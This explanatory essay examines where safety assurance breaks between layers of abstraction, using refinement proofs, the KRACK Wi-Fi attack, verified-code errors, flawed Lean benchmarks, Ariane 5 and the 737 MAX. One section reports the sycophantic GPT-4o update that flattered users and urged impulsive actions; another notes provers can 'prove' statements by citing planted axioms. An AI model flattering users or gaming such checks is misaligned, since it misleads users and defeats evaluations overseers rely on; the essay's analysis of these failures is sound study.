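# Where assurance arguments break between layers of abstraction

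## Assurance arguments, the layers they cross and how a crossing can fail

An assurance argument is a structured case that a system has a stated property, for example that an autopilot will hold its altitude or that a reactor will shut down when it overheats. Engineers write such arguments for systems whose failure could kill people, because testing alone is not enough. A commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. The rest of the confidence has to come from reasoning about how the system works and how its makers built it.

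The reasoning has three parts. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment. The argument is the chain of steps from the evidence to the main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's guide to their method, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), splits the use of evidence into two steps. A "measured" claim records what the evidence is, such as "the software passed all 4,000 tests". A "useful" claim states what the evidence means, such as "the software will hold altitude in service".

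The useful claim follows from the measured one only if many other things are true. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the soundness of a test campaign depends on three smaller claims: that the means of judging the results is sound, that the procedure is sound, and that the tested software is the actual software. No test result supports the last claim, though it looks too obvious to write down.

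### Layers and seams

A layer is a description of a system at one level of detail. A seam is the step where people treat a guarantee established for one layer as holding for the next. The table lists the layers of a flight controller and of a service that answers questions with a language model.

| Flight controller | Language-model service |
|---|---|
| Requirement: hold the altitude the pilot has set | Intended conduct: give no dangerous medical advice |
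| Physical model: equations for how the aircraft responds to its controls | Evaluation: test questions and a rule for scoring the answers |
| Source code: the program as engineers write it | Weights: the learned numbers that define the neural network |
| Machine code: the instructions a compiler makes from the source code | Inference stack: the software and hardware that turn weights and an input into an output |
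| Processor: the chip that carries out the instructions | Harness: the program around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and settings |
| Sensors: the instruments that report height and speed | User input: whatever people type or upload |

The rows do not match one for one, and the columns' different labels matter less than how each system is produced. Engineers write the flight controller's source code to satisfy a specification, which states what the system must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. A compiler then derives the machine code from the source. Training produces a model's weights without deriving them from a statement of intended conduct, and the evaluation samples what they do afterwards. Developers can still present the result as an assurance argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), for example, applies Bloomfield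 and Rushby's method to a case about cyber misuse, which includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day.

### Refinement

For conventional software, there is an exact account of what should carry a guarantee from one layer to another. We call the upper layer the model and the lower layer the implementation. A run is one complete execution, written as a sequence of states. Let A be the set of runs the model allows, and C the set of runs the implementation can produce.

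The two sets usually describe different things, so they need a translation, the abstraction map α. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, explain it with a screen. One layer describes the characters on display and the other describes pixels, and no statement about pixels refines a statement about characters until someone fixes which patterns of pixels count as which characters. With the map in place, the implementation refines the model when everything it can do, seen through the map, is something the model allows:

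α(C) ⊆ A

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define refinement in this way. Now let P be the set of all runs with some desired property, such as "the aircraft never goes below 300 metres". The model has the property when A ⊆ P, and the guarantee follows in one line:

if α(C) ⊆ A and A ⊆ P, then α(C) ⊆ P

Refinement is also transitive, so if the machine code refines the source code and the source code refines the design, the machine code refines the design. Engineers can therefore prove the property once, at the design level, where the description is short.

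The conclusion applies only to α(C), the implementation as represented by the map α, so it doesn't cover anything α discards, which could include timing. The argument also requires α to be defined for every state the real machine can enter. *Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes attacks that push a program into "weird states", which exist in the running system but have no counterpart in the model.

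Any proof of refinement also assumes that some things are correct without proving them. These form its trusted computing base, which commonly includes the proof checker, the operating system and the hardware. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, covers bugs that researchers found in three verified distributed systems. It reports that the bugs were in the specifications, the tools and the unverified code around the proved core, and that the researchers found none in the proved components. In one case the prover crashed, the build tool missed the error message, and the build produced an unverified program. An evaluation of a language model also takes some things on trust, including the scoring rule and the identity of the model behind the service's name.

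### A false assumption

Most proofs about programs have the form "assuming Y, X holds". *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) gives the example of binary search, a fast way to look up an entry in a list, which works only if the list is already sorted.

For the flight controller, suppose engineers prove that the program never lets the aircraft sink below 300 metres, assuming that a fresh altitude reading arrives every 50 milliseconds. In service the processor also handles radio traffic, and on a busy day a reading arrives 400 milliseconds late. An aircraft descending at 20 metres per second loses one metre in the assumed interval and another eight during the delay. The proof is valid, but its timing assumption is false of the layer below, so the aircraft can produce runs that the model ruled out, and α(C) ⊆ A fails.

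If an assumption is false, the proof no longer guarantees the property, but the code may still have it, because provers sometimes add an assumption only to make the proof easier. A true assumption can also become false later. As Computer Things also notes, an outside vendor can change the format of its responses long after the proof is finished and the code is in use.

### A property that refinement does not preserve

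Here the assumptions can all be true and the refinement proof correct. Take a specification that allows a program to output either 0 or 1, on a computer that also holds a secret bit. Write each run as a pair, the secret first and the output second. The specification allows four runs:

(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)

Under the specification, someone who sees the output 0 learns nothing about the secret, since 0 can occur with either value. Suppose a programmer writes an implementation that outputs the secret. Its only runs are (0,0) and (1,1). The specification allows both, so the implementation refines it and preserves every property of single runs, including "the output is 0 or 1". But the implementation isn't confidential, because anyone who sees the output knows the secret.

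Confidentiality is a property of the whole set of possible runs. Whether (0,0) leaks the secret depends on whether (1,0) is also possible. Refinement permits an implementation to drop runs, and here it dropped exactly the ones that kept the observer from learning the secret. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a set of runs a hyperproperty. They show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that, whenever they hold for a set of runs, also hold for all its subsets. Lamport and Schneider's rule of thumb is that a property survives refinement if it is stated only in terms of all runs, but may not if it also requires some further run to exist. Confidentiality in the example has this further requirement, because for every run and each value of the secret, there must be a run with that secret and the same output.

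Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, extend the leak from one bit to a whole cryptographic key. Their specification has one operation, which returns true or false. Their "devious" implementation copies the private key into a hidden number. Each call returns true if that number is even and false if it is odd, then halves it and drops any remainder. With a key of 13, four calls return false, true, false, false. Reading false as 1 and true as 0, from the last answer back to the first, gives 1101, which is 13 in binary. The implementation is a valid refinement, and formal methods tools would accept it.

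Jaeger and Hardin have a malicious developer in mind, but the problem can arise without one. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) examines a program in which several threads share a stack, a simple data store. No choice of thread order reveals the program's secret when the stack is idealised, but some choices do when it is replaced with a published concurrent stack that correctly refines the ideal one.

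This problem can be avoided, but the solutions have drawbacks. A specification can leave the programmer no choice of output. Jaeger and Hardin consider that impractical, and they show that a program with a fixed output can still leak by waiting 10 units of time for one secret and 20 for another. A better option is to require observational determinism, meaning that the system looks deterministic to anyone without clearance. Refinement preserves that requirement, and *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) describes programs that meet it as immune to this type of attack. Another approach is to strengthen the definition of refinement. Under the definition in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), a lower layer counts as a refinement only if it keeps two conditions that together rule out leaks, so someone has to prove those conditions at every boundary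 between layers.

Refinement can fail to preserve averages as well as secrecy. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is average response time over all executions. If an abstract model allows both fast and slow runs, an implementation with only the slow ones is a valid refinement with a worse average. This matters for AI because evaluations mostly report rates, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. A rate is a property of a collection of runs, so even a correct proof of ordinary refinement would not show that the rate is preserved from one layer to the next.

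### Layers that agree only approximately

Equations for an aircraft never match the aircraft exactly, and computer arithmetic rounds its results, so strict refinement is too demanding a requirement. A limit on the disagreement, together with a margin, can replace it.

Define the distance between two runs as the largest gap between them at any moment. Define the margin of a run as its distance from the nearest run that violates the property. The margin rule is then:

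if the layers differ by at most d, and the margin exceeds d, the property survives

The rule holds because the real run is within distance d of the model's run, and the margin guarantees that no run that close violates the property. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) establishes the rule for requirements with time limits, such as "if the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units".

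Suppose the simulated aircraft must stay above 300 metres and its lowest point is 312, a margin of 12. If the real aircraft is never more than 8 metres from the simulated one, it also stays above 300. If the lowest simulated point is 305, we can't tell from this rule whether the real aircraft stays above 300, because it could dip to 297.

Many systems behave differently each time they run, even on the same input. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires only that the distance stay below a limit with high probability. If the distance is at most 8 metres on 99% of flights and the margin exceeds 8 metres on 98%, the chances of failure add up to at most 3%, so the property holds on at least 97%. The paper also distinguishes inputs with a known distribution, such as ordinary sensor noise, from inputs that an attacker might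 choose, for which the limit has to cover the worst input. A public language-model service takes its input from strangers, so its limit has to cover the worst input too.

Two systems with similar statistics are not necessarily a small distance apart. Qin and colleagues point out that two systems can satisfy a requirement equally often while their individual runs look nothing alike. Likewise, two versions of a language model with the same benchmark score may fail on different questions.

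The margin rule also requires a measure of distance under which small differences do little harm. Such a measure exists for altitude but mostly not for text, where "take the tablets" and "do not take the tablets" differ by two words but give opposite instructions.

### Three questions for an AI analogue

An AI system's evaluated behaviour is what it does in the tests on which claims about it rest. Its deployed behaviour is what it does in actual use. Whether a known engineering failure has a counterpart that could separate the two depends on three questions:

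1. Is the evidence about one object and the claim about another?
2. Does an unchecked equivalence link them?
3. Would the established engineering remedy work for the AI case?

The analogue is direct if all three answers are yes. It is partial if the first two are yes but the remedy fails or only partly works, and absent if either of the first two is no.

Evidence about the wrong object can be worth nothing at all, however much of it there is. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a program for judging test results that engineers validated thoroughly on the previous version of a system. The requirements have since changed a little. To weigh the evidence e for a claim c, they compare how likely e is if c is true with how likely it is if c is false:

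(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The old validation would have had the same result whether or not the program can judge the changed requirements, so the two probabilities are equal and the weight is zero. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording doubts about assurance arguments, gives a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as an example of a reason for doubt.

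Suppose a company evaluates one file of weights but, through a clerical error, serves another under the same name. The evidence is then about a different file from the one the claim is about, and only the name links them. Engineers catch this kind of error by computing a digital fingerprint of each file and comparing the two, which works as well on weights as on any other file.

Now suppose the company knowingly serves a newer version of the model, with a little extra training, and relies on the old test results. An engineer who changes one module of a conventional program can often trace which requirements the change affects and retest only those. Extra training can change many weights at once, and nobody can reliably tell from those changes how the model's behavior will change. The company can repeat the whole evaluation, but it can't safely choose which parts to repeat, so retesting a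 model is only partly analogous to retesting conventional software.

If the company instead scores a random sample of last week's real conversations and claims only that last week's service met its standard, the evidence and the claim are about the same thing, so there is no analogous gap between them. A claim about next week would reintroduce the gap.

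## From what is wanted to what is written down

The highest level at which an assurance argument can break is between what people want from a system and the specification they write for it. Engineers can check a design against its specification and code against the design, but they have nothing formal to check the specification against.

A proof establishes α(C) ⊆ P, that every run of the implementation has the stated property. Let W be the set of runs people would accept if they saw them. People want α(C) ⊆ W, which the proof guarantees only if P ⊆ W. But W has to be written down before it can be used in a proof, and writing it down produces another specification, W′, which raises the same question of whether it matches W. A better prover would not help, because at some point a person has to read a formal statement and judge that it is what they meant.

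Provers can still expose some bad specifications by showing that no system could satisfy P, or that P permits a run everyone agrees is unacceptable. A search that finds no such defect doesn't establish P ⊆ W, because P may still permit an unacceptable run that nobody thought to check for.

### Two sound proofs and a broken Wi-Fi protocol

WPA2, a protocol for protecting Wi-Fi traffic, has two main parts. A handshake gives a client, such as a laptop, and an access point, such as a home router, a fresh session key. A second protocol then encrypts the data with that key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that the handshake keeps the session key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key.

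The client and the access point start from a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the password. In message 1 the access point sends a random number. The client picks another random number, computes the session key from the secret and both numbers, and sends its number back in message 2. The access point computes the same key and sends message 3. The client answers with message 4 and installs the key, which means it starts encrypting with it. Installing a key also sets the client's packet counter to its starting value. The counter goes up by one with each packet, so no two packets encrypted under one key should have the same counter value.

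In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that breaks this protection without guessing the password. Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, sets out the steps:

1. The attacker imitates the access point on another radio channel and relays messages between it and the client. From there the attacker can block messages but can't yet read encrypted data.
2. The attacker lets messages 1 to 3 through and blocks message 4. The client installs the key anyway and starts sending encrypted data.
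3. The access point has received no message 4, so it sends message 3 again.
4. The client accepts the repeat and installs the same key a second time, which resets its packet counter.
5. The client's next packets reuse numbers it has already used with this key.

The blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* at first described the attacker as replaying message 3, then corrected this to say that the access point resends it in the main attack. The new copy has a higher replay counter, so it passes the client's check for replayed messages.

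Reusing a packet number with the same session key breaks the encryption because it repeats the keystream, the string of bits that the client computes from the key and the number. The client encrypts each packet by combining it with the keystream using exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that undoes itself when repeated. If packets p₁ and p₂ use the same keystream k, the attacker sees p₁ ⊕ k and p₂ ⊕ k. Combining these cancels k and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₂, so anyone who knows or guesses p₁ can compute p₂. With two of the three encryption protocols, the attacker can also forge packets.

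Following the standard made a device vulnerable. Vanhoef found that Windows and iOS violated the standard by not accepting a repeated message 3, which protected them from this attack, but a related attack on the key for broadcast traffic still worked on them.

KRACK doesn't contradict either proof. The session key stays secret, and the attacker can't impersonate either side in the handshake. But the encryption proof assumes that packet numbers never repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake guarantees this. In slides for a talk, Vanhoef (2017) wrote, "The combination was not proven secure!" The original standard didn't help, since its pseudo-code described how a client should process certain messages but not when.

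The 2005 proof assumed that the sequence number of the group key, which encrypts broadcast traffic, only ever increases. This is the proof's one false statement about real devices, since implementations that follow the standard can violate it, as Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) point out in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*. The 2005 model also omitted the encryption layer and treated each handshake as a linear sequence of messages, without the transitions that allow a counter to reset. Cremers and colleagues consider any one of these simplifications enough to hide the original attack.

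### Writing down the missing requirement

The first official repair prohibited devices from reinstalling a key already in use. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed it with messages from a power-saving mode. They made the client install a newer group key, so that the older one was no longer in use, and then reinstall the older one. The practical harm was small because the attacker could only replay broadcast traffic. But the rule again covered less than its purpose required, and Vanhoef and Piessens called for formal models of the standard.

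Cremers and colleagues built the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to include the KRACK attacks. It covers the handshakes, the power-saving mode and the encryption, and deliberately makes the harsh assumption that the attacker learns a key if any packet number repeats under it. Without countermeasures, the attacks appear in the model. Two countermeasures are enough to prove that the keys stay secret and that the two sides authenticate each other. The client must not reset the counter of a currently installed key, and it must delete the group key before going to sleep. The analysis took about 70 lemmas, and the hardest part of proving the session key secret was showing that packet numbers never repeat.

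Even this model has limits. Cremers and colleagues neither proved nor disproved that an attacker can make a client reinstall a group key, and they left out faults in individual devices. In their model, the attacker can learn the shared secret only through an explicit step, such as watching someone type the password. They knew that WPA2 permits password guessing but treated it as inherent in the design. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) alters their model to allow weak passwords and shows a further attack, PMKID, in which the attacker obtains a value derived from the password and tests guesses against it offline.

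Formal analysis can also improve a specification before attackers find the fault. *What a Mesh* (2026) gives the first formal verification of the new handshake in WPA3, the successor to WPA2. The analysis found previously unrecognised vulnerabilities in the specification, and the latest revision of the standard includes most of the proposed patches.

### A wrong constant in libcrux

The WPA2 proofs left out a requirement, whereas a 2026 dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, concerns one that was written down incorrectly. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, a post by the security consultancy Symbolic Software, reports the error in the library's specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys that is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

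ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3,329 into d bits and later decompresses them. The standard defines the decompressed value of y as 3329y/2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division by N in whole-number arithmetic, a program adds N/2 first and then drops the remainder. Here N is 2^d, so the correct formula is

⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The specification instead had

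⌊(3329y + 1664) / 2^d⌋

The constant 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down, and belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3329. With d = 4 and y = 1, the exact decompressed value is about 208.06. The correct formula gives 208, but the specification's formula gave 312. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification's formula gave 832 instead of 0.

Symbolic Software states that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d in use. That is true for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero.

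The code that users run had the correct formula, so a proof that it met the specification would have failed, and someone would have had to find out why. But the build settings made the prover accept that module's proofs without checking them, while the project's status table listed the module as verified. Checking the proof would have exposed this error only because the code and the specification differed. If the programmer had also copied 1664 into the code, the proof could have succeeded and the library would have computed the wrong function.

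In a later post, Symbolic Software (2026) reported that a specification in the library's digital signature code was wrong. The specification described processor instructions, and the proofs used it as an axiom, so they rested on a false premise.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026), argues that verification removes whole classes of bugs from the code it covers, but that users must still trust the prover, the compilers and any unverified code. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and Symbolic Software's post was a reply to that sentence. They disagree partly about what counts as a "bug". The rounding error was in what the documentation presented as verified, and it did not make the running code give a wrong answer.

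Bhargavan reports specification errors in HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines of verified source. In nine years they twice found bugs in the high-level specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Symbolic Software likewise reported bugs in libcrux, some in unverified code and some in specifications and proofs. Specification bugs were rarer in HACL*, but its developers could count only the errors that somebody noticed, and a proof does not reveal a wrong specification when the code agrees with it.

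### Do theorem-proving benchmarks measure theorem proving?

In benchmarks for AI systems that prove theorems, each problem is a formal statement in Lean, a language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks every proof against that statement. This makes the benchmarks look unusually trustworthy, but the kernel can't check whether the statement matches the problem in ordinary language that it is supposed to express.

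Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited 13 released versions of five widely used benchmarks. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was defective. The rest are warnings, such as a division with no guard against zero.

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified defects |
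|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath (full version) | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet (original version) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F (seven versions) | 244–488 each | 37–193 each | 0–13 each |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These totals are not error rates, because many versions contain the same problems and 199 findings concern one practice in ProverBench, where files contain axioms or placeholders for missing proofs. That practice still matters because if a file asserts a statement as an axiom, a system can "prove" the statement by citing the axiom.

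Other defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. A translator who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but means something else. One early CombiBench problem had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. The English text of one ProverBench problem was itself wrong. It gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with u = y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the left side should be u + x√3. The Lean version also leaves out the definition of u, so swapping x and u would not be enough to fix it.

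Such defects can raise or lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two AI provers on 20 problems with certified defects. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. On corrected versions, one prover solved three and the other two. In ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original problems and so easier to prove, and repairing them lowered the pass rates. A benchmark with both kinds of defect can give a plausible overall score that measures proving ability poorly.

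A strong prover sometimes exposes the mistake. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, solved Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Language models can also compare the English and Lean versions directly. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

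### The tests GPT-4o passed

An evaluation suite for a chatbot is also a specification. Developers want good behavior, write tests for it, and treat a model that passes as one that behaves well. In the notation above, P contains the behavior that passes the tests, and W contains the behavior the developers want.

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

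OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own account of the review. The offline evaluations, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to the old and new versions, the small share of users given the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results, released the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

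The Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidelines for how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. As with packet numbers in WPA2, the requirement existed in one document, but nobody had added it to the check that depended on it.

The A/B result could not have filled the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby's measure weighs evidence by how much more likely it is if a claim is true than if it is false. If test users like a flattering model at least as much as a frank one, their approval has no weight as evidence for the claim "the model is not sycophantic", or counts against it. With illustrative approval probabilities of 0.6 for a frank model and 0.7 for a flattering one, the weight is (0.6 − 0.7)/(0.6 + 0.7), or about −0.08. The update's training had also introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the problem.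 The A/B tests also measured thumbs ratings, so the training and the test shared a bias.

The expert testers came closest to checking the model against W, because they judged it by their own understanding of good conduct. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to the release process and let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

### Applying the three questions

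The answer to the first question is yes, because the evidence is about responses to test prompts and the claim is about conduct that people would accept in use. The answer to the second is also yes, because the link between them is an unchecked assumption that passing the tests amounts to behaving well.

The engineering remedies only partly work for guidelines on AI behavior. After KRACK, Cremers and colleagues could extend their model to include the attack and then prove that the countermeasures prevented it in every run of the model. A new sycophancy test, by contrast, covers only some conversations and can't rule out sycophancy in the rest. The Lean auditors could search by machine for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, but a prose guideline against flattery is too imprecise for such a search.

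Independent review carries over better. In libcrux, anyone who compared the code with the specification could see a disagreement that signaled an error. A disagreement between testers and metrics can also signal an error in a chatbot, if it is allowed to delay a release. Developers can also run a new test on a model with a known fault, such as the withdrawn GPT-4o update, and reject the test if the model passes. This checks the test only against faults people have already seen, so the analogue here is partial.

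## From actual conditions of use to the conditions assumed

A system that meets a correct requirement in every condition its engineers considered can still fail when people use it in other conditions.

Let E be the set of conditions the engineers considered, such as all flights below 12,000 metres, and U the set of conditions that occur in use. A proof shows that the system has the property everywhere in E, while a test campaign shows only that it had the property in a sample from E. Either supports a claim about use only if U ⊆ E. The results have zero weight in Bloomfield and Rushby's measure for a condition outside E.

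Engineers sometimes extend results beyond the range they tested. This can be reasonable for physical structures, because a beam that bends slightly under 100 kilograms will bend slightly more under 101. The same reasoning doesn't hold for software, because a program can work for every value up to 32,767 and fail at 32,768, which is roughly what destroyed the first Ariane 5.

### A new rocket with old software

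The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, it lost all guidance information, veered off its path and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to code that served no purpose in flight.

The code ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends the results to the main computer, which steers the engine nozzles. The unit and its software were nearly the same as on Ariane 4. Before launch, a function in the software aligns the instruments by finding which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it quickly without repeating the alignment, which normally takes 45 minutes or more.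 Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function after lift-off, but the project kept it running so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The function calculated the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers knew that such conversions could fail, so they checked every one and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, reasoning that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

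They were right about the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The margin applied to Ariane 4's trajectory, and Ariane 5's differed from it by more than that margin. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. An outside reviewer would have struggled to notice the assumption, because the source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected.

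The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one on standby. The failure took less than three seconds:

1. At 36.7 seconds the horizontal bias exceeds the limit in the standby unit. The conversion causes an error and the unit shuts down, as its specification requires after any error.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shuts down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sends out diagnostic data, which the main computer treats as flight data.
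4. The main computer swings the nozzles to correct a deviation that has not happened.
5. The rocket turns more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and at 39 seconds the air pressure starts to tear it apart.

The standby unit was meant to take over if the active one failed. If two units fail independently, each with probability p, they both fail with probability p². For p = 1/1,000, that is one in a million. This calculation works for random hardware faults, but these units ran the same software and measured the same motion, so any value that stopped one would stop the other. The probability of losing both to such a fault is p, and the standby unit gives no protection against it. Both units were in perfect working order when they shut themselves down, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed the shutdown rule on a culture of addressing only random hardware failures.

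### The test that left out the real unit

The unit's own tests exceeded the environmental stresses expected on Ariane 5 but did not include the rocket's countdown and trajectory, because the specification did not contain them.

The project had another chance to find the fault at a facility that simulated complete flights with much of the real equipment connected. It originally planned to connect the real inertial units and feed them artificial sensor signals. In 1992 it decided to use software models of the units instead, because it considered the units fully qualified already and the facility's electronics could not produce signals precise enough to test navigation. The units also worked in steps of 1 millisecond while the simulation used steps of 6 milliseconds, and only a model could imitate a failed unit.

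The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project should have tolerated a less accurate simulation to test the whole system together. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the actual flight's trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

Several of the board's recommendations would make it possible to check whether U ⊆ E. The board wanted engineers to state every restriction on the use of a piece of equipment, identify the code's assumptions about the values it receives, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests.

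### The 737 MAX that Boeing analysed

Ariane 5 ran unchanged code under new conditions. Boeing changed the 737 MAX's design after assessing it, and also made a wrong assumption about the pilots.

The system at fault was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that responds to a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Erroneous activations contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

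MCAS originally worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall. This history comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The Indonesian accident report, as quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), concluded that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment specified.

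Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators of the change many times, and that staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had watched the expanded system in flight tests. But an international panel of regulators found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the low-speed function. Both accounts can be true, because many people may know that a design has changed while the analysis behind the safety claim still describes the old one.

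Even the figure of 2.5 degrees understated what MCAS could do, because it applied to each activation separately. The system reset whenever the pilot used and released the electric trim switch (FAA, 2020). If the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, regardless of its current position. Two activations could therefore add up to 5 degrees, less whatever the pilot had reversed in between. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. When Indonesian investigators simulated two activations with no response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move.

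### One sensor and four seconds

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether this made the system vulnerable to a single failed sensor. In June 2016 another engineer told colleagues that MCAS would shut down immediately if the angle-of-attack data were faulty, but it did not do so on either of the flights that crashed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, made one movement per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

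Boeing accepted a single sensor partly because it expected pilots to deal with a failure. It assumed they would recognise an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency, and respond within about four seconds. On that basis it rated the failure as "Major", and according to the Indonesian report, as quoted by AirInsight, this rating did not require a more rigorous analysis. Such an analysis might have shown that the assumption about pilots was wrong.

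Boeing already had evidence against this assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot responded in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had passed it on to the FAA. The international panel found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times.

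The simulator tests also left out most of what a crew would see and hear. Besides triggering MCAS, a false angle-of-attack reading can set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produce wrong airspeed and altitude displays. So the pilots, like Ariane's standby unit, were a backup made less effective by the fault it was supposed to correct. After the crashes, Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

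Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, describes how the stick shaker started just after take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. The captain found that the left instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, warned that the aircraft was diving. MCAS pushed the nose down three times before the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser and switched off the electric trim. The procedure worked and the flight landed safely, but the crew took longer to recognise the problem than Boeing had assumed.

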